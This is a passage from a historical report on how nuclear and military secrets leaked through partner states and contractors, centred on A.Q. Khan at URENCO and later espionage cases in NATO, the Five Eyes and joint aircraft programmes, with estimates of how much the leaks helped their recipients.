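FDO also let Khan take papers home, according to a secret government report of July 1979 that the Dutch radio programme Argos obtained. VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005) describes the report. FDO needed English versions of some reports on how to manufacture centrifuge parts, and Khan volunteered his wife as the translator and carried them home to her. These reports had the lower grades of classification, so they may even have been within his security clearance, but they contained the manufacturing detail that a country trying to build centrifuges would need. FDO's head of personnel, who was also its security inspector, listed the reports for the investigators.

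The partnership created some of this work. A purely Dutch project would have had no German designs to translate into Dutch, and probably less need for reports in English.

### Which machines did he see?

| Centrifuge | Where the design came from | Evidence that Khan could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| CNOR and SNOR | Netherlands | A long-standing assumption among specialists that he took these designs |
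| G-1 and G-2 | West Germany | His translation work at Almelo in late 1974 |
| 4M | Netherlands | FDO's own list of his tasks, and reports he took home |

While Khan worked at FDO, the company helped develop the 4M, which in 1979 was the most modern version of the centrifuge. The July 1979 report concluded that he had been able to gather all of FDO's centrifuge knowledge, but it said only that he "can" have seen the 4M drawings.

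A handwritten list of Khan's assignments in the annexes to that report includes translating 4M production reports from 1975, studying metals for the machine and its drive, and testing welds in the pipes that connect the centrifuges. Khan also often visited a firm closely linked to FDO that made and assembled 4M motor parts between 1972 and 1975. Argos concluded that he certainly had access to the 4M. The annexes establish that he worked on the machine and handled reports about making it, but not that he had a complete set of drawings.

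The centrifuges that Khan's network later sold to Iran and Libya provide further evidence of which designs he took. Laufer traces Pakistan's first model, the P-1, to the German G-1, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had also equated the two. However, the Dutch Campaign Against Arms Trade's *More advanced Dutch Urenco nuclear technology leaked to Pakistan, Iran and Libya* (2005) cites a senior official who had worked on both the Iranian and Libyan investigations. The official told the trade journal Nuclear Fuel that the machines had no connection with the G-1 and that their "finger prints" were Dutch. Some details resembled the 4M, including a rotor made of four tube segments.

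The official's account deserves more weight because he knew the results of both investigations. But a resemblance between two machines cannot show who passed on the design, and the campaign group itself asked whether someone other than Khan had leaked the 4M.

The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005) describes Khan as having even wider access, including to top-secret files on every aspect of enrichment, although his work was meant to involve only confidential material. The newspaper relied on a report by Dutch anti-nuclear activists, so this account is weaker evidence than FDO's own list.

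### "Plausible", but not proved

The Dutch government gave parliament a public version of its inquiry report in February 1980. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, an entry in a critical online history of Dutch nuclear power, quotes the main findings. The investigators could not establish beyond dispute that Khan had deliberately retained secret centrifuge data or given them to a foreign power. But they found it "plausible" that Pakistan had obtained sensitive enrichment knowledge through him, and that this had saved it considerable time.

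The public version left out the 4M. Parliament did not get the fuller report until December 2005, when the ministries released the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005) with some names removed.

Ministers have since disagreed about whether Khan took blueprints. In 2004 the foreign minister, Ben Bot, wrote that the machines in Iran and Libya strengthened the suspicion that Khan had stolen blueprints. Two years later the economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, told parliament that Khan had probably taken none and had mostly reconstructed what he knew. Brinkhorst pointed out that Khan had later asked for technical details, which he would not have needed if he had known everything.

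That argument is weak because Khan could have had copies of many drawings and still needed help with the rest, or with points that a drawing does not explain. Laufer and the Los Angeles Times both describe him as leaving with copied designs. It is safest to conclude that he took substantial design knowledge with him, though nobody has publicly established how much was on paper and how much he had memorised.

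### Why the list of suppliers mattered

According to Laufer, Khan left with contact information for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. A drawing gives the size and shape of a part, but a buyer still has to find a company that can make it accurately enough from the right metal. URENCO and its contractors had already found such companies.

Brinkhorst thought Khan was more likely to have taken knowledge of suppliers. He explained that the government had hesitated to publish the 1979 report because it named suppliers alongside important centrifuge parts, forming a kind of shopping list. The government still considered that list sensitive about 30 years after Khan had left.

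Pakistan began using Khan's supplier contacts before he left the Netherlands. In August 1975 S. A. Butt, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for high-frequency inverters, which control centrifuge motors. Butt could have found one company by himself, but Pakistan later bought many parts from Dutch firms that Khan knew. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, refers to the export of 6,500 tubes of a special hard type from the Netherlands.

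Khan also met future suppliers through his work. FDO's list of his tasks mentions visits by a "Mr Sleebos" in connection with the welding tests. Argos identifies this visitor as Henk Slebos, who became one of the main suppliers of Pakistan's weapons project. According to Stop Wapenhandel's *Dr. A.Q. Khan Case*, an Amsterdam appeal court sentenced Slebos in January 2009 to 18 months in prison, six of them suspended, for illegal exports to Pakistan.

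FDO also did business with Pakistan. Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB*, a list of documents released under the Dutch freedom of information law, lists a summary of those deals among the annexes to the 1979 report. The deals may have been legal, but they gave FDO a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the country its former employee was working for.

### Veerman's warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO and a friend of Khan's, said he became suspicious after seeing secret centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Krista van Velzen, a Socialist member of parliament, said in the 2006 debate that Veerman had repeatedly warned FDO's management and that nobody listened.

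FDO's failure to act mattered most because the company could have restricted Khan's access without proving a crime. The official records of Veerman's contacts with the authorities begin after his warnings to FDO. *Overzicht documenten*, the list of papers used in a government inquiry into Veerman's treatment, includes a local police report from June 1976, when Khan had been in Pakistan for six months, and a conversation with the BVD that September. Veerman may have had earlier contacts with officials that do not appear in these records, but on this evidence it was his warnings to FDO that could have stopped the theft.

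The Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found it plausible that FDO had changed Frits Veerman's duties and then dismissed him because he had reported Khan, according to a ministerial answer to the Tweede Kamer. The Dutch Socialist Party's article *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) says that the police arrested Veerman and interrogated him for three days in an Amsterdam prison.

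Veerman also accused the BVD of intimidating him in about 30 conversations. The inquiry's list contains records of only three, one in 1976 and two in 1979. In January 2022, nearly a year after Veerman died, the interior minister expressed regret but told the Tweede Kamer that she could not identify any government conduct that had harmed him. Regardless of what the BVD did, employees at other contractors could see that Veerman had lost his job after reporting a colleague.

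### Did the Dutch let him go?

Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began to monitor Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he asked about technical matters outside his work. The interior minister told the 1979 committee that Khan's unusual interest had come to light in 1975. If Laufer is right, Dutch intelligence was already watching Khan when UCN gave him the German design papers.

In October 1975 FDO moved Khan off centrifuge work at the urging of a security official from Economic Affairs. A second BVD investigation did not establish that he had obtained vital information. The transfer ended his access but did not recover any papers he might already have copied, and he probably inferred from it that he was under suspicion. On 15 December he left for Pakistan, supposedly on holiday, and later resigned by post.

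Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* (2005) quotes Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, as saying that American intelligence had wanted the Dutch to leave Khan free so that it could follow him and learn more. Lubbers added that the Dutch backed off again in the 1980s because he thought Washington had the final say on prosecuting Khan.

The Dutch government denied having evidence of this. The justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, told parliament that Lubbers had only been speculating, and that intelligence officers did not usually visit an economics minister. The second point is unconvincing, because Economic Affairs was responsible for the security of the centrifuge project. The interior minister said that the Dutch service knew of no American request to let Khan go, but he refused to say whether it had discussed him with the CIA.

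Lubbers's account has weaknesses too. He belonged to the parliamentary committee that questioned the interior minister about Khan in 1979, yet its report does not mention an American request. Like Lubbers, Laufer writes that American officials twice dissuaded the Dutch from arresting Khan, but he places this in the late 1970s and early 1980s, after Khan had left. The claim about 1975 therefore depends mainly on Lubbers's memory.

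Lack of evidence could explain why the Dutch did not arrest Khan, even without American pressure. Donner said that prosecutors needed firm evidence of an offence and did not have it until 1979, when Pakistan's enrichment project became known. But the Dutch did not need such evidence to keep an uncleared visitor out of Almelo or to stop him taking reports home.

### A conviction for two letters

The case became a public scandal in 1979 after a German television report. The Dutch could not prove that Khan had stolen the designs, but prosecutors charged him over two letters he had sent from Pakistan asking a former FDO colleague for secret details of centrifuge parts. In 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison.

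An appeal court overturned Khan's conviction because he had not received a proper summons. Donner dated the ruling to 1983 and Laufer to 1985. The later date fits better with the prosecutors' decision to close the case in 1986. They saw little point in a new trial, because Pakistan would not extradite him and they did not know where to send another summons. Van Velzen objected that Khan had since visited the Netherlands several times, sometimes with official permission.

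The criminal file has disappeared. Donner thought court staff had probably destroyed it in the 1990s under ordinary archive rules, but nobody had recorded its destruction. Kernenergie in Nederland reports that a vice-president of the Amsterdam court suggested the CIA might have taken it. Nothing in the public record supports that suggestion. Without the file, it is harder to check why prosecutors gave up.

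### The Germans who helped Iraq

URENCO's German side also leaked secrets, so the fault did not lie only with the Dutch. In the late 1980s three German centrifuge specialists, Bruno Stemmler, Walter Busse and Karl-Heinz Schaab, helped Iraq with its secret enrichment programme. All three had worked for MAN Technologie, a Munich company that developed centrifuges for the German partner in URENCO. They supplied advice and design information, and Schaab also sold Iraq rotors made of carbon fibre, which can withstand higher speeds than the metals in Pakistan's first machines.

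International inspectors uncovered much of this after the 1991 Gulf War. Schaab fled to Brazil, whose supreme court refused to extradite him. He later returned to Germany, where a court convicted him of treason in 1999.

These men were Germans who had worked for a German company. The Dutch security service had no part in vetting them, and the Dutch had not let them into a German factory. Khan had gone home to work on his own country's weapons programme, while the Germans sold their knowledge to a foreign government. In both cases, a contractor's specialists leaked the information, and the authorities understood the leak only after the recipient had used the information.

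The German case also shows the limits of URENCO's response to Khan. In the autumn of 1979 the joint committee agreed to monitor more closely how each country applied the security rules, yet this did not prevent the sales to Iraq less than ten years later. Closer monitoring of factories may have helped in other ways, but it offers little protection against a specialist who already has the designs at home or has memorised them.

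### How shared responsibility weakened control

As Khan's access grew, nobody appears to have been responsible for checking whether his clearance still covered it. Economic Affairs had rated the post, the BVD had vetted him for that post, and FDO then gave him other tasks. When UCN let him into Almelo, it relied on the consent of FDO, his employer. The Americans had similarly relied on Britain's assurance about Fuchs, but in Khan's case the assurance passed between two firms that both benefited from his access.

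The West German government had even less control. The G-2 was a German design, but its security at Almelo depended on how a Dutch ministry had rated a job in Amsterdam. The published accounts do not mention any German official who approved Khan as the translator. If the owner of a design had had to approve each reader by name, Germany could have asked why a Pakistani metallurgist with a low clearance needed to see the G-2 design.

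Information about Khan was also scattered. Veerman had seen the drawings, FDO knew which reports Khan had taken home, a ministry official had become suspicious, and Butt was shopping for parts from Belgium. Each fact could have had an innocent explanation, but together they would have been alarming. Donner defended the prosecutors by saying that Veerman had never contacted them. That may be true, but a photographer could hardly have known which of several authorities to tell.

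The governments' response suffered from the same division. According to Hansard (1979), the British energy secretary told the Commons that the joint committee had met on 19 September and found the existing rules adequate in principle. The committee had not yet received the Dutch report on Khan. Britain had reviewed its own procedures and assured its partners that it was following them fully, but Khan had not worked in Britain. In The Hague, members of the parliamentary committee complained that civil servants were investigating other civil servants' mistakes, and said the government should have appointed independent outsiders.

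Many of these failures could have happened in a national programme. FDO, UCN, the BVD and both ministries were Dutch, and the Netherlands could still have lost the CNOR, SNOR and 4M designs if it had worked alone. The consortium's clearest effect was to put German designs within Khan's reach as well, so a Dutch contractor's failure exposed German secrets. British and German oversight might have compensated for this if their officials had checked who was reading the papers at Almelo, but the joint committee did not strengthen its monitoring until nearly four years after Khan left.

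## Have later alliances and joint weapons programmes leaked through partners?

Since the atomic spy cases, partners have leaked secrets from aircraft programmes, intelligence alliances and NATO. Fuchs and Khan were foreigners in the countries where they did the most damage, but most later leakers worked in their own countries, for the government or a local firm, on secrets that another state had shared.

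### Engineers at partner firms

Alfred Frauenknecht was a senior engineer at Sulzer, a Swiss company that built engines for the French Mirage fighter under licence. In the autumn of 1968 he began passing the engine drawings to Israel. France had stopped the delivery of 50 Mirages that Israel had bought, and the drawings gave Israel a way round the embargo through a Swiss licensee.

Frauenknecht was one of the people responsible for keeping the drawings secret, and his duties included destroying plans after Sulzer had copied them onto microfilm. JTA's *Israelis Have No Comment on Report* said that, according to Swiss officials, he burned waste paper instead and hid the originals in crates, which went across the Rhine by barge to West Germany. NZPA-Reuter's *Mirage Plans* reported that the crates held some 200,000 documents weighing more than two tons. Sulzer expected the originals to be destroyed,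 so nobody there would have missed them.

Reports of Frauenknecht's payment differ by a factor of ten. NZPA-Reuter gives 85,000 Swiss francs, while JTA's *Frauenknecht Gets 4 1/2 Years at Hard Labor* gives 860,000, or about 200,000 dollars. The larger sum matches what the Swiss attorney general said Frauenknecht had confessed to receiving. The judges accepted that greed had not driven him, though they thought he had been interested in becoming rich. According to his Los Angeles Times obituary, *Alfred Frauenknecht; Convicted of Selling Jet Secrets to Israel* (1991), he said he felt morally obliged to help the Jewish people after the 1967 war.

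Switzerland expelled the Israeli military attaché, as JTA's *Swiss Oust Israeli Aide for Connection with Alleged Theft of Mirage Plans* reported, and then jailed Frauenknecht in 1971. The theft may have mattered less than its size suggests. MiGFlug's *IAI Nesher and Kfir*, an article on a commercial aviation site, gives two competing accounts, one that Israel already had a full set of Mirage drawings and the other that the French manufacturer quietly supplied what Israel needed.

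Britain, Italy and West Germany jointly developed the Tornado combat aircraft. Manfred Rotsch was a planning manager at Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm, the West German firm that helped to build it. He had moved from East Germany in 1954. Like Fuchs, he came from a country where the government that admitted him to secret work could not make proper inquiries.

In July 1986 a court sentenced Rotsch to eight and a half years for passing Tornado secrets to Moscow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East and West Germany Make a Spy Swap*. At his trial he was described as "the KGB's longest-serving spy in West Germany". When police arrested him in 1984, The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984) repeated a newspaper claim that his KGB links went back only to 1982. The trial description is more reliable because investigators had by then had almost two years to study the case.

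Within weeks of the arrest, a senior official in Bonn called the damage irreparable (NZPA-Reuter, *Spy’s harm ‘irreparable’*). Rotsch's firm was also helping to plan the next joint fighter, then known as Jäger 90. Britain and Italy kept working with West Germany on the aircraft, which eventually became the Eurofighter. France left the project in 1985 because of a dispute over design and leadership, not the espionage. Bonn sent Rotsch east in a prisoner exchange in 1987, about a year into his sentence.

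Prosecutors believed that Helmut Kolasch, a businessman born in Vienna, had separately leaked documents on the same two aircraft, the Tornado and the Eurofighter. He had allegedly supplied Moscow with documents since 1971, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Reports ‘Biggest Blow’ at Soviet Spying*, which describes his arrest. Russian intelligence continued to approach staff at joint European firms after the Cold War. In 2008 an executive at the helicopter maker Eurocopter admitted passing on documents for 13,000 euros, although he claimed none was classified, according to DW's *German Eurocopter Worker Admits Spying for Russia* (2008).

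### Allies that hold each other's intelligence

In an intelligence alliance, each member receives copies of what the others collect. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence this way as the Five Eyes, so an American agency depends on British and Canadian vetting even if no British or Canadian official enters its building.

Geoffrey Prime worked for GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications, from 1968 to 1977. He told the Soviet Union a great deal of what he knew, both while he worked there and afterwards until November 1981, according to the government's summary of an official inquiry in Hansard (1983). The inquiry found nothing to contradict his claim that he had acted alone.

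Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, said in 1982 that Prime must have alerted the Soviets to what Britain knew about their defences and how it had found out. In the statement, which the Margaret Thatcher Foundation has published, she added that he had damaged American interests. A government that learns how others read its messages can change its codes or equipment, and every ally then loses the information.

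The positive vetting that Britain had introduced after the Fuchs case did not expose Prime. Police first arrested him for molesting young girls, and he confessed to spying only after his wife found equipment under the floorboards, according to Declassified UK. He received 35 years for espionage and three for the sexual offences. Thatcher said the intelligence agencies were strengthening their vetting on the inquiry's advice (Hansard, 1985).

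Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, sold Russia intelligence that allies had shared. He walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in July 2007 to offer his services, and the navy made him an officer a year later. By then he had been in the armed forces for more than a decade and had access to systems carrying Five Eyes information, according to The Moscow Times' *Canadian Sold Secrets to Russia for $3,000 a Month*. He continued until his arrest in January 2012. In February 2013, a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison and fined him 111,817 dollars, the amount he had received, according to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Sentence in R. v. Delisle* (2013).

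Canadian officials disagreed about the damage. Days after Delisle's arrest, the defence minister, Peter MacKay, said the case had not affected international relations. A year later, Brigadier-General Rob Williams told the sentencing hearing that Delisle had caused "exceptionally grave damage", according to CP24's *Navy officer who sold secrets apologizes to family*. MacKay spoke before anyone could have finished assessing the losses, and he had good reason to reassure allies. Williams had more evidence but was speaking in support of the prosecution's case.

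A senior official of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service warned in The Moscow Times' *Canadian Spy Damaged Country's Credibility* that allies might cut Canada off from some intelligence. Canada stayed in the Five Eyes, though the public could not easily tell if an ally had begun to send it less. The other members also faced risks from their own people, since the Americans Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira leaked shared secrets.

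### NATO headquarters

Each NATO member chooses and clears its own delegation to the alliance's headquarters in Brussels. In 1998 Major Pierre-Henri Bunel was chief of staff of the French delegation, according to Fox News' *Serbia awards top medal for bravery to former French spy*. While NATO was considering air strikes on Yugoslavia over Kosovo, Bunel gave details of the plans to Jovan Milanovic, a Serbian agent in Brussels. Expatica's *Ex-French officer who gave Serbs target info given medal* reports that he later admitted this.

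French prosecutors charged Bunel in October 1998. NATO did not start bombing until the following March, so its planners had about five months to change the targets he had revealed. A French military court convicted him of treason in December 2001 and sentenced him to five years, three of them suspended. He was free in 2002. Only France decided his punishment, although pilots from several countries would have flown the missions. World Socialist Web Site's *France* (2001), a left-wing account, contrasts the sentence with the fierce language used against him in court.

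Another French officer had come under suspicion over contacts with Belgrade. France recalled him to Paris, but an embassy spokesman could not remember what had happened to him afterwards, according to Salon's *Kosovo culture clash* (1999). Foreign policy experts told the magazine that many French officers sympathised with the Serbs, who had fought on France's side in both world wars. National vetting may easily miss such sympathy, because French officials would have been looking for disloyalty to France, and an officer could feel warmly towards Serbia without being disloyal.

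Rainer Rupp, a West German who worked at the same headquarters, went undetected for much longer. For more than a decade he took documents home, photographed them and passed them to the Stasi, the East German security service, which sent them on to the KGB. Some of the documents were classified "Cosmic Top Secret", NATO's highest level. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), he stopped only when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and investigators did not identify him until 1993, when they could use the Stasi's files.

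### China and Galileo

Bunel and Rupp betrayed the governments that had sent or vetted them. A member government can also use a partnership for its own purposes, as some American observers expected China to do with Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system.

The European Union and China signed a cooperation agreement in 2003. China's National Remote Sensing Center joined the body that managed Galileo's development in October 2004, according to Times Higher Education's *China and Europe*. China, the first participant from outside the European Union, promised 200 million euros, including 70 million for its part in the development phase.

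The Chinese centre, not the Europeans, chose the Chinese firms that would do the work. FlightGlobal reports that the centre gave a contract to China Galileo Industries, whose owners included the state aerospace group China Aerospace Science & Technology. European officials must have known about China's own ambitions, because the agreement, published by the Council of the European Union, recognised "the advanced state" of Chinese satellite navigation and named its Beidou programme.

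*E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* expressed the American worry at the time, holding that Europe would be indirectly helping to modernise the Chinese army and that preventing the transfer of technology would be almost impossible. Beidou advanced quickly. According to Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*, by the early 2010s it looked likely to be fully operational before Galileo, and the two sides were arguing over overlapping signals. Overlap is a military problem because an army that jams its enemy's signal may also jam its own.

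None of this proves a leak. China had a navigation programme before it joined Galileo, and Europe had agreed to teach Chinese engineers whatever they learned under their contracts. Beidou's success would be evidence of diversion only if someone could trace a particular part of the system to restricted Galileo material, and nobody has publicly done so.

### The hacked subcontractor

In July 2016 a hacker broke into the network of an Australian aerospace engineering firm with 50 employees. The hacker took about 30 gigabytes of data, including material on the F-35 fighter, which the United States had developed with several partner countries. The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, did not learn of the breach until November, according to SecurityWeek.

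iTnews' *Hacked Aussie defence firm lost fighter jet, bomb, ship plans* reports that the Australian firm was "four levels of subcontracting down" from the main contractors. Its data came under American export rules that restrict who may receive military technology, but American officials were not there to check how the firm protected its computers. SC Magazine's *Australian official* reports that an Australian government spokesman described the material as commercially sensitive but not classified.

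As in the Khan case, where German designs reached a Dutch subcontractor, the secret was held by a firm at some distance from its owner. But investigators blamed an outside hacker, possibly working for a state, and did not accuse any employee, so this was remote theft rather than a leak by partner personnel.

### How the cases compare

| Route | Case | Admitted through | What leaked | How it came to light |
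|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee's employee | Frauenknecht | Switzerland | French Mirage engine drawings | Arrest in 1969, about a year after he began |
| Contractor's employee | Rotsch | West Germany | Tornado secrets | Arrest by counterintelligence in 1984; officials gave no details |
| Ally's intelligence staff | Prime | Britain | Signals intelligence, including methods | Arrest for sexual offences, then his wife's discovery |
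| Ally's intelligence staff | Delisle | Canada | Five Eyes intelligence | Arrest in 2012, after more than four years |
| National delegate at a joint headquarters | Bunel | France | Plans for NATO air strikes | Charged in October 1998, the year of the leak |
| Employee at a joint headquarters | Rupp | West Germany | NATO documents up to the highest classification | Stasi files, after East Germany had ceased to exist |
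| Possible diversion by a partner government | China in Galileo | European Union | No proved leak | Not applicable |
| Remote theft | F-35 data | An Australian subcontractor | About 30 gigabytes of restricted data | The Australian agency learned of it four months later |

The atomic and URENCO cases fit the pattern of all six cases of human betrayal, in which a person trusted by one state or its contractor exposed another state's secrets. They are less typical in where the leak happened. A state can keep a foreign scientist out of its own laboratory, as Groves did when he refused Nunn May another visit to Chicago, but it cannot block a GCHQ analyst or a Swiss engineer this way, because the secret has already left the country.

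Foreign birth was also less common among the later leakers. Of the six, only Rotsch had moved from a hostile state. A rule against refugees or foreign nationals might have excluded Fuchs and Khan but would have let in Frauenknecht, Prime, Delisle, Bunel and Rupp.

The partners reacted more mildly than the United States did after the war. None of the six cases is known to have ended a partnership. Fuchs was arrested while the three governments were still negotiating a joint programme. NATO, the Five Eyes and the Tornado programme were already established when their leaks became public, and the members would have lost much more by leaving.

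*How the Secrets Moved East* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1997) reports that the KGB's technology collectors often found items in Europe or Japan that they could not get in the United States. Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer in Tokyo in the late 1970s, recalled paying an engineer "maybe $100,000 for something that costs $5 million". Yet about 60 per cent of the technology the Soviets stole came from the United States, so allies were often a second choice. The United States also had more technology worth stealing, so the figure does not show that Americans guarded their secrets less well.

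### Why a clean record proves little

Galileo had many member states and a partner with a rival system. No major leak through that partner has become public, but this doesn't show that the programme kept its secrets. Secrets had already leaked from the Tornado programme by 1983 and from Rupp's office by 1992, before either leak was publicly known.

Spies were often discovered for reasons that had little to do with the security of the programme they had betrayed. Prime's wife found evidence under the floorboards after the police had visited about another matter. Rupp was exposed because East Germany collapsed and its files survived; otherwise he might have retired undetected. Russia's intelligence archives have never been opened in the same way.

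The KGB's theft of Western technology is a larger example. Only a few American officials suspected its scale, and nobody documented it until 1981, according to *The Farewell Dossier*, an account on the CIA's website. That year Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer disillusioned with Soviet life, began giving documents to French intelligence. He supplied about 4,000 pages and identified 250 KGB officers collecting technology in the West and their sources in Western industry, according to Oleson's *Farewell Dossier* (2024). Rotsch may have been one of those sources, since he was arrested three years later, but the West German authorities did not say how they had found him.

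Oleson reports that this branch of the KGB had at least 77 agents in American companies and laboratories by 1975. Most of their employers would have reported no known leak. Vetrov helped for less than two years before Soviet police arrested him for killing a passer-by who had interrupted his attack on his mistress.

Governments may also keep a suspicion secret. In 1983 British and West German intelligence investigated a retired West German officer who had served at NATO, and his secretary, over attempts to obtain Tornado secrets. They took no action against either, according to a newspaper story repeated in NZPA-Reuter's *Attempt to gather aircraft secrets*. The pair may have been innocent, but the public record would be the same if they were guilty and the evidence was too weak or too secret for a court.

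If a programme has leaked twice, and each leak has a one-in-five chance of ever becoming public, there is a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8) that neither will, leaving the programme with a clean public record. The one-in-five figure is illustrative, because nobody can count the leaks that remain hidden.

Many joint programmes with no known spies may have had none, but the lack of a known case is not enough to show which programmes those were.

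## How much did stolen secrets help those who received them?

A leak does little harm if the recipient cannot use it. A government that wants a nuclear bomb needs uranium, factories and skilled people as well as the knowledge of how to build one. A stolen design supplies only the knowledge, so it saves time only if a lack of knowledge was delaying the programme.

Suppose a country needs four years to make its plutonium and would need six to design a bomb by itself. A stolen design saves it two years. If its scientists could have designed the bomb in three years, the theft saves no time, because the country would still have to wait for the plutonium. These figures are invented, but the Soviet and Pakistani programmes both struggled for years to get materials or parts.

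### How much time did the Soviet Union save?

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated in 1951 that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Nunn May and Greenglass had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The committee reasoned that the American programme would probably have been at least that much further ahead if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945. That measures how much the secrets would have helped a country with American factories and uranium, which the Soviet Union did not have. The estimate also counts Pontecorvo, although nobody has proved that he spied before he defected.

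The historian David Holloway studied the question from the Soviet side, using archives and interviews with people who had built the bomb. According to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article about his book, the best estimates are that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. It tested its first in August 1949, so the spies saved it roughly one and a half to three years. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years.

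Some Soviet intelligence veterans later gave the spies most of the credit for the bomb. *The Khariton version*, a 1993 article by Yuli Khariton and Smirnov, rejected that claim. Khariton had led the design of the bomb, so both sides were defending their reputations. A wartime note by Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, is better evidence. In it, he told an official that espionage had allowed his team "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

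A saving of about two years seems reasonable, but it is a comparison with a programme that never existed.

### Why the early leaks had little effect

The British report that a uranium bomb was feasible reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, but nobody acted on it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says this was because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap, since the information seemed too good.

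Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. According to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), Kurchatov's laboratory had only 74 staff, 25 of them scientists, by April 1944. In May 1945, when Moscow already had Fuchs's first reports from Los Alamos, Kurchatov and Beria asked for about 400 more people.

The bombing of Hiroshima changed the scale of the project. Two weeks later Stalin made building a bomb the country's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project. About half of them were looking for uranium or mining it.

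### A year saved by captured uranium

Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, reports that the Soviet Union had only 1.5 tons of uranium at the end of 1940. In the spring of 1945 the secret police, who had taken over the mines, counted 430 tons of ore. When Stalin ordered the crash programme that August, his officials did not know where the rest of the uranium it needed would come from.

A Soviet team that included Khariton found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the find saved them a year in building their first experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946. If so, this one stockpile saved almost as much time on the reactor as the congressional committee's minimum estimate for all the atomic spies together. American troops had meanwhile removed about 1,000 tons from a part of Germany assigned to the Soviet occupation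 zone. The uranium shortage eased after 1946, when the Soviets found large deposits in their zone. They also took ore from Czechoslovakia.

Production caused further delays. The first plutonium-producing reactor had to close for a year. The Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, although Fuchs had been reporting on gaseous diffusion since 1944. Holloway says that the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued every enrichment method. The congressional committee had assumed that stolen knowledge would spare the Soviets the American mistakes, because the United States had built three kinds of enrichment plant before it found that diffusion was the best. Kurchatov first aimed to have a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss the date.

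### A copied bomb

Fuchs alerted Soviet physicists to a problem with plutonium that they did not know about, having none to test. Plutonium from a reactor gives off stray neutrons, which would set off a simple gun-type bomb too early, so the Americans had turned to implosion. Without Fuchs, the Soviets might have discovered the problem only after building the reactor to make the material.

The bomb the Soviets tested in 1949 used the American plutonium design. Holloway thinks it was probably not an exact copy, because reproducing every detail would have cost more. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had chosen the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Holloway says the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type weapon if the Soviets had obtained highly enriched uranium sooner.

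The scientists still had to check what the spies supplied. In September 1945 Beria's committee set up Bureau No. 2 to translate and process foreign material. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and let them do the work. Some believed another secret Soviet group had been working on the same problems. Beria did not fully trust the scientists either. After the 1949 test, he asked a physicist who had watched an American explosion in 1946 whether this one looked the same.

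Checking a result is usually quicker than discovering it, but it still takes good scientists, and the Soviet Union had them. In 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated, without help from spies, that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235.

Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb allows a rough comparison. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American design, and Soviet officials gave it to Zeldovich's group but not to a second group that included Andrei Sakharov. The Soviets tested Sakharov's design first, in August 1953. By then the Americans had abandoned the design Fuchs described, so the leak may even have slowed Zeldovich's group.

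Other secrets were useful even without factories to apply them. Carnegie Quarterly credits Fuchs with showing Moscow how few bombs the Americans had after the war, nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947. He left Los Alamos in mid-1946, so he could at most have helped Moscow estimate the 1947 figure. Even an estimate would have helped Soviet negotiators judge how seriously to take an American threat.

### What Pakistan still had to buy

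Pakistan had much less industry than the Soviet Union. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) concludes that Pakistan could not have developed centrifuges or nuclear weapons without extensive foreign help. The supplier contacts that Khan brought from the Netherlands may therefore have been worth as much as the designs.

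The P-2, the more advanced of Pakistan's two main centrifuges, has about 100 different components, so a plant with 10,000 of these machines would need about a million parts. Khan spent the late 1970s building a network of foreign businessmen and experts to supply his programme. In 2006 Pakistan still depended on other countries for spare parts, special materials and instruments.

Khan's URENCO designs also did not cover the bomb itself. China gave Pakistan significant help with that in the early 1980s, according to Albright and Hinderstein.

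The Dutch inquiry found it plausible that Khan's knowledge had saved Pakistan considerable time, but the time saved is hard to estimate. International inspectors had no access to Pakistan's enrichment plant, so they could not establish when it first worked. Pakistan tested its first bombs in May 1998, more than 22 years after Khan left the Netherlands. That gap overstates how long Pakistan needed to develop a bomb, because it was responding to Indian tests earlier that month and could probably have built one long before.

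### How the technology reached Iran, Libya and North Korea

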